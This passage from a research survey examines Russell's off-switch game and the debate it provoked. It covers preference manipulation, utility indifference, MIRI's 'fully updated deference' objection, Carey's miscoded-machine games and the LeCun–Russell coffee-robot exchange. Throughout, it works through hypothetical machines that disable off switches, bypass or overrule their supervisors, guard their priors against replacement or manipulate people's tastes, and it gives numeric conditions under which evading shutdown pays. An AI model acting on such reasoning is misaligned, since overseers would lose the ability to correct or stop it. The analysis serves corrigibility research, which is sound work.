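The discussion so far assumes that it is good for a machine to satisfy people's preferences, which some philosophers and AI researchers dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished between what people say, what they intend, what they choose, what they would choose if well informed, what is good for them and what is morally right. A machine aligned with one of these can violate another.

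People's preferences adapt to their circumstances. A girl who grows up where girls do not go to school may sincerely say that she does not want to go, and a machine that satisfies this preference helps keep her out of school. Russell could reply that his machine predicts which whole life she would prefer, and that she might well prefer an educated life if she could compare the two. But someone has to decide which version of her makes the comparison. Russell's own account of how preferences form suggests that the problem is common. He thinks people acquire many of their preferences by adopting those that would explain the behavior of the people around them, and that culture and propaganda mold preferences to suit existing power structures.

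A machine could mold a person's preferences itself. Suppose a woman wants to learn the piano, and the best help a machine can give her is worth 6. It could instead nudge her, over a year, into loving game shows, a life she would rate 9 by her new tastes and 1 by her old ones. The first principle does not specify which tastes to use. Under her new tastes, manipulating her scores higher than helping her. Using her old tastes would avoid this, but the same rule applied to a six-year-old would hold him to a six-year-old's idea of a good life. Russell lists this as an open problem, asking whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

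*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, models a person whose cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, can change under the machine's influence. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment in this setting. Every one either allows influence that people would not want or makes the machine too cautious to be useful. These were the obvious candidates, though a good definition may still exist.

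Malicious preferences raise a different difficulty. Russell told Gardels that a simple utilitarian AI, which maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities, would automatically respect the variety of human outlooks. For example, an action that affected only Chinese people would reflect their preferences, and likewise for Americans. But suppose a thousand people hold a belief that requires a stranger's death. If each gains 1 unit of utility from his death and the stranger loses 500, the sum favors killing him. Russell says the stranger's right to life wins "every time", which limits how much weight such a belief can have. Most people would agree, but this limit is a separate moral principle that doesn't follow from adding up preferences. *Human Compatible* does something similar when it cautiously allows designers to discount the pleasure that some people take in others' suffering.

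Adding up preferences also requires a common scale, and behavior does not provide one. If Anna rates a new park 3 and a new road 1, while Ben rates the park 1 and the road 2, the park wins by 4 to 3. Multiplying Ben's numbers by three would not change his choices, even among gambles, because only the proportions between his numbers affect what he does. But the road would then win by 7 to 6. A machine that had watched Ben all his life would still need someone to tell it how much his wishes count against Anna's. Russell lists such comparisons among the open problems too. He also told Gardels that conflicting preferences force a trade-off whether an AI system, the United Nations or God makes the choice. That is right, but it does not show that summing utilities is the right way to make the trade-off.

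Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues went further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that people often have no complete ranking of options for a machine to discover. Someone torn between a career in music and one in medicine may not prefer either, but she isn't indifferent. If she were, an extra $100 a year for the medical career would decide the matter, and it does not. There is no number for how much a music career is worth to her, but a machine built on the second principle would assume there is one and try to estimate it. Russell and his colleagues have studied people who do not know their own preferences, but that work assumes those preferences exist.

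Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good doctor works in roughly this way. She does not try to estimate her patient's ranking of all possible futures, and she will refuse some of his requests. Gabriel likewise looked for fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements. Russell would probably object that a negotiated standard is one more thing people write down in advance, and that it will omit something. Agreed standards could limit what a machine may do while uncertainty about preferences guides it within those limits, but satisfying preferences would then no longer be the machine's only objective.

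Experiments could settle part of this. Researchers could offer people hard choices, improve one option slightly, and ask again after giving them time and good information. If most people then reached a stable answer, a hidden ranking would be a reasonable model of their preferences, and a machine could sensibly be uncertain about it. If the gaps in their preferences remained, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would be right that the machine is trying to estimate something that does not exist. How much Ben's wishes should count against Anna's is a moral and political question that data about their behavior cannot answer.

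## The proof that an uncertain machine lets itself be switched off

The program's central theorem sets aside most of the difficulties with preferences by considering only one person, one machine and one proposed action, and by assuming that the action has a definite value to the person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague asked when a machine that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it working. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable it because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

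### The three moves

Suppose a gardening robot could cut down an old apple tree that shades its owner's vegetable beds. Cutting it down is worth 10 to her if she would welcome the extra light, and −20 if she is attached to the tree. She knows which is true. The robot doesn't, and based on its evidence it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first case and 0.2 to the second. This example is invented, but its structure comes from the paper.

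The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing its owner, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait, in which case she either allows the felling or switches the robot off. With *U* for the value of the felling to her, the payoffs, which both of them share, are:

| Robot's move | She presses the switch | She does not |
|---|---|---|
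| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. To calculate the value of waiting, the robot needs a model of what she will do. Suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the felling if it is worth at least zero to her and stops it otherwise. Then waiting is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an average of 8, so the robot waits.

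Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, as the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. Here Δ is 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot would give up at most 4 units of its owner's utility to keep the switch working.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

By Theorem 1, if the person is rational, Δ is never negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the machine also assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad, Δ is positive and waiting is better than any alternative.

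The proof compares waiting with each alternative in turn. Waiting and acting at once lead to the same result whenever the owner wants the tree felled. They differ only when she does not, and then waiting saves her the loss, an advantage of 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting and switching off lead to the same result whenever she wants to keep the tree. They differ only when she wants it gone, and then waiting secures the gain, an advantage of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages:

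Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) }

Here E is an average and Pr is a probability. Neither term can be negative, which proves the first part of the theorem. If both probabilities are above zero, both terms are too, which proves the second part.

The argument works for any spread of possible values. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's book in which an assistant called Rob might book Alice an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. On average, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and booking is worth 40 while asking is worth 40.5. The theorem still holds, but the game leaves out any downside to asking. If the question annoyed Alice by even 1 unit,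 Rob would do better to book without asking.

### The value of free information

The theorem is closely related to an older one in decision theory. L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each showed that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates her beliefs by conditionalization, as Graves (1989) recounts in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. Conditionalization is the standard rule for revising probabilities after learning something for certain. Good's version dates from 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note.

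The robot gains by waiting because someone who receives information can still do whatever she would have done without it, and she changes her plan only when the change looks better. The self-driving car that listened to its passenger gained in the same way. Russell's slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, make this connection in a note beside the theorem, "cf non-negative value of information".

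The match is not perfect. Neth points out that a machine that defers learns the person's answer but also gives up the choice, so it cannot hear "no" and go ahead anyway. This matters only when the person can be wrong, since a machine that was free to ignore a perfectly rational person's answer would still follow it.

### When the person makes mistakes

Let the owner give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. Waiting is now worth

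0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.8 and the robot still waits. Waiting is better than acting only while her error rate *e* is below one third.

One third is also the error rate above which her refusal is no longer a good enough reason to spare the tree. Suppose she errs 40% of the time and says no. She may be attached to the tree and right to refuse, or she may want the light and have refused by mistake. Weighted by their probabilities, the first possibility contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × (−20) = −2.4 and the second 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2, so felling the tree still has a positive expected value. A robot free to ignore her would therefore fell the tree whatever she answered and expect 4, while one that left the decision to her would expect only 3.2.

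The two kinds of mistake need not be equally common. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a formula that covers any belief and any pair of error rates. They thought the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because it includes an irrational player, and replaced her with a rational one who sometimes has the reverse of the real utility function. (*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the complaint about the original and offers another reformulation.)

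In the tree example, their formula gives 8(1 − *b*) − 4*c* for waiting, where *b* is the chance that the owner blocks a felling she would have welcomed and *c* is the chance that she allows one she would regret. If she approves everything, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, so waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. If she never allows a regrettable felling but blocks 60% of the welcome ones, waiting is worth only 3.2, so the robot bypasses her even though she seems the safer supervisor.

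Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled a "noisily rational" person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where *β* measures how unreliable she is. At *β* = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as *β* grows her decisions approach coin flips. With *β* = 10, the tree's owner stops a welcome felling 27% of the time and allows an unwelcome one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4. The value of waiting falls to 4, the same as acting, when *β* is about 19.

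They then gave the machine a Gaussian (bell-curve) belief about *U* and plotted Δ as the curve's center and width changed. With a rational person, Δ grows as the curve gets wider and shrinks as its center moves away from zero in either direction. With the tree example's mean of 4 and standard deviation of 12, Δ is about 3.1. Halving the standard deviation reduces Δ to 0.9, and a standard deviation of 2 reduces it to 0.02. So a machine that is nearly certain of *U* has almost no incentive to wait, even for someone who never errs.

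For a person who does err, their second theorem splits Δ into a benefit and a cost:

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

The machine's belief has mean *μ* and variance *σ*². *π*′ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to her rises, and *C* is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The expected loss from deferring to her is calculated as if her interventions were random. The benefit of deferring is large only if the machine is uncertain and her decisions closely follow her interests.

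A machine should sometimes not let a person switch it off, because the person is too likely to make the wrong decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the child "a big red off switch". The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school, and the toddler has little idea what to do if something goes wrong. Suppose driving on is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01, and the passenger errs with probability *e*. Driving on is then worth 9.7 and waiting for the passenger's decision is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the car should wait only if the passenger errs less than 2% of the time. The main dispute about the theorem is whether a far more capable machine would come to treat adults like toddlers.

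Designers cannot avoid the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the game where the machine gets a noisy reading of a customer's preference, and found that the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

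### A machine that is certain

Corollary 1 covers a machine that puts all its probability on a single value of *U*. Such a machine finds waiting optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. If the gardening robot is certain that felling the tree is worth 10, waiting is worth 10(1 − *e*). With a perfect owner that equals the value of acting, so the robot has no reason to bypass her, though no positive reason to wait either. If she errs one time in a hundred, waiting is worth 9.9 and the robot fells the tree. (The paper prints the two cases of its formula for this result the wrong way round, but the conclusion follows from the definition of Δ.)

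Even if the owner loves the tree, a robot that is certain she doesn't makes the same calculation and disregards her for the same reason. In the original example, where the robot gave a probability of 0.2 to her loving the tree, it would have tolerated an error rate of almost a third.

### The contrast with utility indifference

Earlier work had tried to make a machine accept shutdown by altering its utility function. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. The agent gains by preventing the press if the shutdown reward is too low, and by causing it if the reward is too high.

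Utility indifference, a correction based on a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same utility whether it works normally or shuts down. If normal work is worth 100 and shutdown 20, the correction adds 80 for shutting down. The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not sacrifice any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

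The agent also will not sacrifice any value to keep the button effective. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery obey the button would reduce the value of normal work from 100 to 99. Because the correction always makes shutdown worth as much as normal work, the agent expects 99 with the safeguard and 100 without it, whether or not the button is pressed, so it leaves the safeguard out. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the gain from omitting the safeguard and however bad runaway machinery would be under the shutdown utility function.

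The correction can even reward the agent for arranging its own shutdown. In another of their examples, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and normal work appears to be worth 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount on tails, so the agent builds the arm because it expects 10 instead of 5.

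Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the difference between the two results to how each model treats the person. If she presses the switch with some fixed probability, regardless of what the tree means to her, waiting is worth between 0 and 4. That can equal the value of the best alternative but never exceed it, so a designer can at best make the machine indifferent between the two. Waiting is strictly better only when the machine treats a press as evidence that its plan is bad for her. The gardening robot with its rational owner would give up as much as 4 to keep its switch working, while the indifferent agent would give up nothing.

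One advantage of indifference is that the agent in *Corrigibility* shuts down when someone presses the button, even if that person has terrible judgment. The gardening robot, by contrast, is no longer willing to wait once its owner errs more than a third of the time.

### The exact claim and its assumptions

Theorem 1 shows that waiting for a person's decision maximizes a machine's expected payoff if that payoff is the person's own utility and she will stop a proposed action exactly when it would make her worse off. Waiting is the only optimal choice if the machine thinks the action could either help or harm her. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the theorem among the formal work that people have used to argue against the claim that shutdown is hard to secure. The theorem supports that argument only for machines that meet its conditions, and it does not establish whether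 engineers can build one.

The theorem itself names two conditions: the person's rationality and, for a strict preference, a belief that leaves both signs of *U* possible. The surrounding model supplies the rest:

- The machine maximizes expected utility, and the utility is hers.
- She knows what the action is worth to her, although she cannot write her utility function down. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that people know everything the machine knows, and finds that the machine sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational.
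- The machine has the right model of how she decides.
- Waiting costs nothing, and the machine does as promised once she has answered.
- The game is played once, with a single decision to make.
- Her decision about the switch is the machine's only new source of information about *U*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the last assumption an important limitation. If the gardening robot could learn the truth from its owner's diary, it could disable the switch, read the diary and then decide. That would be worth 8, compared with 6.8 for waiting for an owner who errs one time in ten.

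## The objection that uncertainty does not secure deference

Theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that has long warned about advanced AI, accept Russell's account of the danger but doubt his remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call their main objection the problem of fully updated deference. A machine has a reason to defer to people while they know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it loses that reason once it has learned what it can from them. The theorists think a capable machine could learn about its goal from nearly everything it observes, as the gardening robot could from its owner's diary. That robot did best by disabling its off switch before reading the diary.

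### What happens as the machine learns

Suppose the robot watches its owner for a year and grows more confident that she would welcome the extra light. As before, felling the tree is worth 10 to her if she would welcome the light, and −20 if she is attached to the tree.

| Probability that she is attached to the tree | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot bypasses her |
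|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the third row, the robot is as confident as the car with the toddler on board. It bypasses an owner who errs more than about 2% of the time, and most people err more often than that on anything complicated.

If the robot has read her correctly, she gets the light she wanted and little is lost. But the robot makes the same calculation if it has misread her, and then it cuts down the tree against her wishes. MIRI's objection concerns this second case. People will rarely need the off switch if a machine's starting beliefs and way of learning lead it to what they really want. They will need it badly if the machine gets this wrong, but by then it will expect no benefit from letting them use the switch.

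The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the case for deference with a machine that has three equally likely theories about whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off, which is strong evidence against blue. If the machine now guesses between the other two, it will be right half the time. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they want, which may satisfy the machine's goal better than a guess would. With a million theories left instead of two, a guess is nearly worthless and shutdown looks better still.

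But the machine can also resist the programmer, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make whichever they prefer. Suppose guessing scores 0.5 by the machine's own standard and shutdown scores 0.6. Staying on and finding out scores close to 1. In the story people want neither paperclips nor staples, but the machine gave that possibility no weight.

The objection applies even before the machine has finished learning. If it predicts that it will resolve its uncertainty next month, it has a reason to stay switched on this month. Designers can't easily avoid this by making it believe that it will never resolve its uncertainty. To defer, it has to expect that what people do after a shutdown will serve its goal fairly well, so it must believe that their behavior is connected to that goal. It can then learn about the goal by studying their behavior. If it believed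 that it could learn nothing from what people do, it would also learn nothing from their attempt to switch it off.

MIRI's theorists add that such a machine would protect its prior just as a standard-model machine protects its objective. If its designers notice that the prior leads to paperclips and try to replace it, the replacement would be a loss by the machine's current standard, because it would lead to fewer paperclips.

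### Errors the machine does not know about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), by Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, made part of this objection precise by allowing for a mistake in the machine's code. In its example, the machine chooses between a safe job worth 1 and a risky job that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which value the risky job has. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the machine scores the −50 outcome as +54. The machine does not consider this error possible.

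The faulty machine values the risky job at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky job whatever the person recommends and however much it learns about her. The error and the disaster coincide 5% of the time, which reduces her payoff by 2.5 on average. Since the highest possible payoff in this game is 2, she is worse off with the machine than without it.

Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. Carey then supposed that the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. The person can now order the safe job and press the switch if the machine starts the risky one. She gets 1 when the code is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 0.9.

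The gain disappears if the faulty machine can bypass the switch. Carey tried two repairs. Offering the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly, so nobody benefits. A simple version of utility indifference works if bypassing the switch reduces the machine's utility, but fails if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, for example because the machine can reuse the switch's parts.

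The off-switch theorem does not cover these cases, since it assumes that the machine's beliefs about the person are correct. Any design fails if its engineers build it wrongly, but an off switch is meant for when something else has gone wrong, so it should work even if very little else is right. In an assistance game, the switch depends on the prior, the reward function and how the machine classifies actions. Carey wanted it to depend on one small module that engineers could verify, in a machine with some incentive to keep that module in place.

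### Which human mistakes the machine tolerates

The other results mostly change the person or her situation rather than the machine's code. In the formula Wängberg and colleagues derived, the machine's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case.

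The robot never has a reason to bypass an owner who approves everything, but as it grows more confident about what she wants, it tolerates fewer mistaken refusals, including presses of an off switch. At first it deferred to an owner who wrongly refused up to half of the fellings she would have welcomed, as long as she never allowed one she would regret. Once it is 99% sure that she wants the light, it bypasses her if she wrongly refuses 3 in 100, because waiting is then worth only 9.6, less than acting without her approval.

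Asking also takes up people's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examined three assumptions of the original game: that it happens once, that the person is rational and that her feedback is free. Minor changes to these assumptions produced machines that avoid correction. A more confident machine gains less from asking, so a smaller burden on the person is enough to outweigh the gain. In the table's third row, asking even a perfect owner is worth only 0.2.

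Freedman and Gleave suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree rather than rejecting the approach, because behavior that falls short of full corrigibility may still protect people from the worst outcomes. The gardening example shows how this could work. If a bad result still has a probability of 0.01 but is 100 times worse, at −2,000, acting at once is worth −10.1 and waiting for a perfect owner is worth 9.9. The robot keeps waiting as long as the owner errs less than about a third of the time. The higher stakes restore the incentive to defer that the robot's confidence had removed. But the robot must recognize the disaster as a disaster, and that again depends on its prior.

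*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a 2025 paper by Alessio Benavoli and two colleagues, models how the machine forms its beliefs about a person's preferences. The person states preferences between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The machine estimates her tastes from these and then decides whether to serve a new recipe, leave things as they are or let her choose. If she is imperfectly rational, the machine must be uncertain about her tastes to leave the decision to her, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

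They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy preferences. A machine that reduced this evidence to a single best estimate never deferred to the person, while three that kept track of a range of possibilities sometimes did. This supports Russell against the standard model, since only machines that remained uncertain deferred, but it does not show designers how much uncertainty is enough.

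In a second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found that a sensible person can look unreliable when she has to choose between options she cannot compare. Asked to choose between a career in music and one in medicine, for example, she may answer differently on different days. A machine that assumes she has a complete ranking will count the reversals as mistakes and so have less reason to defer to her.

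### When the machine knows more than the person

Even a person who never errs can lose her veto. In the File Deletion Game, from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

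| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running it is worth 0.

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she has to decide knowing only her version. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

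The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the user's decision only when the code is modern. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, which is higher than under any other policy. The best assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, even though it shares her payoff exactly and is not mistaken about it.

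If the assistant in this example could tell her which code it has, she could make every decision herself and get (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. The paper proves more generally that an assistant that can report everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring. But letting the two exchange limited messages, or giving the person more information, can make the best assistant defer less often. And an assistant that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer, as in the case of the fully updated machine.

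This problem is more worrying the less a machine can explain. A machine can easily pass on a one-line observation about a piece of code, but a system that has read ten thousand documents before making a recommendation cannot report everything it observed in a form that a person could check before the decision is due.

### Machines that would rather not know

Neth also questions the assumption, common to all these models, that the machine values information. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will conditionalize. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead them. The risk-averse machine in Russell's early Edge essay might be such an agent. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable, so a realistic machine has to approximate it. A machine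 that knows it is only approximating may sometimes be rational in refusing free evidence.

His other argument does not depend on an unusual decision theory. Rob, the assistant that is 90% sure Alice wants the expensive hotel, can gain only 0.5 by asking her. If the chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants is more than about 1.2%, perhaps because the phone line is bad or she is fooling herself, Rob does better by booking without asking.

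Neth concedes that machines might still defer most of the time, but he objects that this is a weak result for a program presented as provably beneficial, and that one failure could be irreversible. This is a fair criticism of the word "provably", but a weaker one of the program as engineering, since a machine that usually defers would be an improvement on one that never does.

### The proponents' replies

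Russell answered the MIRI objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He wrote that one has to picture a machine that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. He maintained that, for the reasons in the original paper, this machine would let people switch it off. A machine with the broad prior he recommends would not be limited to choosing between paperclips and staples.

Simulations provide some support for a broad prior. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that take orders from an imperfect person and infer her preferences from those orders. Robots that also tracked features of the world she did not care about were more obedient than robots with the correct list of features, and they still served her better than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose list omitted something she cared about were less obedient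 than they should have been, and could serve her worse than if they had always obeyed. Designers who are unsure which features matter to people should therefore include extra ones rather than risk omitting some that matter.

The same simulations also support the critics. As the robots learned, they obeyed less, until they followed only correct orders. A broad prior over what a person might want slows this decline but does not stop it. The machine also needs a model of how those wants show in the person's behavior, which the prior does not cover. If that model is wrong, more evidence can make the machine more confident in the wrong answer.

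*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling", a limit on how much a robot can learn about a person's goal by watching her. It appears when the actions that are best for one goal are also among the best for another. Suppose an owner who loves her tree would certainly water the bed around it this morning, while one who cares only about her vegetables would be equally likely to water or to weed. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she loves the tree, seeing her water can raise it only to one third, even if she is perfectly rational. The doubt that remains supports Russell's case for deference only if asking her would reduce it. If her decision about whether to switch the robot off is as ambiguous as her watering, the robot will act on an average of the two goals, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is.

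Russell also rejected the charge that learning preferences merely replaces the problem of writing down the right objective with that of writing down the right rule for learning one. He compared this to saying that writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is no progress toward finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than human preferences, and that looking for one is progress. But he denied that it is progress on shutdown, because people could not stop a machine whose rule was wrong and would not need to stop one whose rule was right.

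Another reply accepts that the machine will bypass people and defends this behavior. Milli and colleagues proved that when a person is imperfectly rational, an ideal robot that acts on her inferred preferences does better than one that always follows her orders. For example, a self-driving car should not obey every order from a toddler riding in it. On this view, a machine that never overruled people would serve them less well, because people are often wrong.

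Neth grants that overruling people can be reasonable if the machine has a reasonable prior, but it can be terrible if the prior is strange. In an example he takes from Russell's book, a machine plans to stop climate change in a way that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and treats people's answers as slightly unreliable, it goes ahead without asking. The right prior is presumably no easier to write down than the right reward function.

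Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience for now. They tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model accounts for them. If it does not, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. This improved the results of robots with missing features, but Carey found a case where it fails. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one will count every order as correctly predicted. It will then repeat the bad action indefinitely, and will never shut down if shutting down is the good action.

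Several of the results against the theorem came from inside the program. Russell co-authored both the obedience paper and the File Deletion Game paper, and both describe where deference fails. He and his colleagues evidently regard the original theorem as a first model to improve on, which answers the accusation that they have mistaken it for a solution, but the theorem still fails in the cases these papers describe.

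### Should deference follow from service, or come first?

Most of this dispute is about where deference should come from. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, as quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), defined a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". In an assistance game, the machine cooperates with what it regards as corrective itself. The two lead to the same behavior while the machine knows much less than people do.

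Russell's side wants deference to follow from the aim of serving people. A machine that defers for that reason can also tell an owner from a toddler, and can ask questions, warn people and hold back in situations no rule covers. The critics want designers to require deference separately, so that it holds even when the machine is wrong about how to serve people. Carey's verified module is one way to do this. Benavoli and colleagues propose another, in which a shutdown instruction has absolute priority, so that no task can justify evading it. If obeying the instruction were merely worth 1,000, a task worth 1,001 would outweigh it. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, likewise ranks deference above the task. An approach called Corrigibility as a Singular Target, which Wilbin outlines in a summary of an interview, goes furthest and makes corrigibility the machine's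 only goal, because any other goal would give it reasons to resist correction.

Requiring deference has drawbacks. The machine obeys a bad supervisor as readily as a good one, and whoever reaches the switch first controls it. Carey's games show that requiring obedience is not enough if the machine can get around the requirement. Proponents of derived deference are also more willing to compromise than the argument implies. Milli and colleagues, for example, require deference at least temporarily, by having their robot obey its first ten orders unconditionally.

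An experiment could settle the practical part. Researchers could build some assistants whose deference derives from uncertainty and others that are separately required to defer. In simulation, they could put deliberate errors into the assistants' priors and models of people, let them learn for a long time, and then have a supervisor try to stop them when they are confident and wrong. If the assistants with derived deference still stopped under the kinds of error engineers really make, the MIRI objection would lose most of its force. If they resisted more as they learned, while the others kept stopping and stayed nearly as useful, designers would have good reason to require deference separately. Russell's theoretical case would be much stronger if someone found a prior under which a machine, even after learning all it can, still treats a person's attempt to stop it as evidence that its conclusions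 are wrong. Yudkowsky and his colleagues have looked for such a prior and regard the problem as open.

No experiment can decide whether a machine that really does know better should be allowed to overrule a competent adult for her own good.

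## How mainstream AI researchers received the program

Unlike MIRI's theorists, who share Russell's worry but doubt his solution, most AI researchers doubted the worry itself and so never considered the solution. But a researcher could reject the worry and still agree with part of the solution. Yann LeCun, for example, thought machines were very unlikely to take over by accident, but like Russell, he wanted machines whose objectives people could keep adjusting.

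### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence doesn't create such a drive "any more than horns do". Evolution gave animals their drives, but in their view a machine will fight for its survival only if somebody builds in that drive. LeCun pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and don't seek to dominate.

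LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Russell and several other researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a machine the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on.

Russell answered with a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions step by step to collect reward. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for power.

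Zador objected that the robot presses only because Russell attached no penalty to pressing. He argued that a real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and if that risk reduced its reward by even 0.02, it would do better to leave the person alone. He compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural solution. Russell replied that he had only described the optimal behavior in the problem as he defined it.

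LeCun said he understood the argument and thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it a "moronic" objective. He compared this to worrying about cars without brakes. He also made five more specific points:

- The robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would put safeguard terms in the objective.
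- They would also build in a way to add new terms when something unforeseen went wrong.
- Any machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses far less intelligent than they are.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

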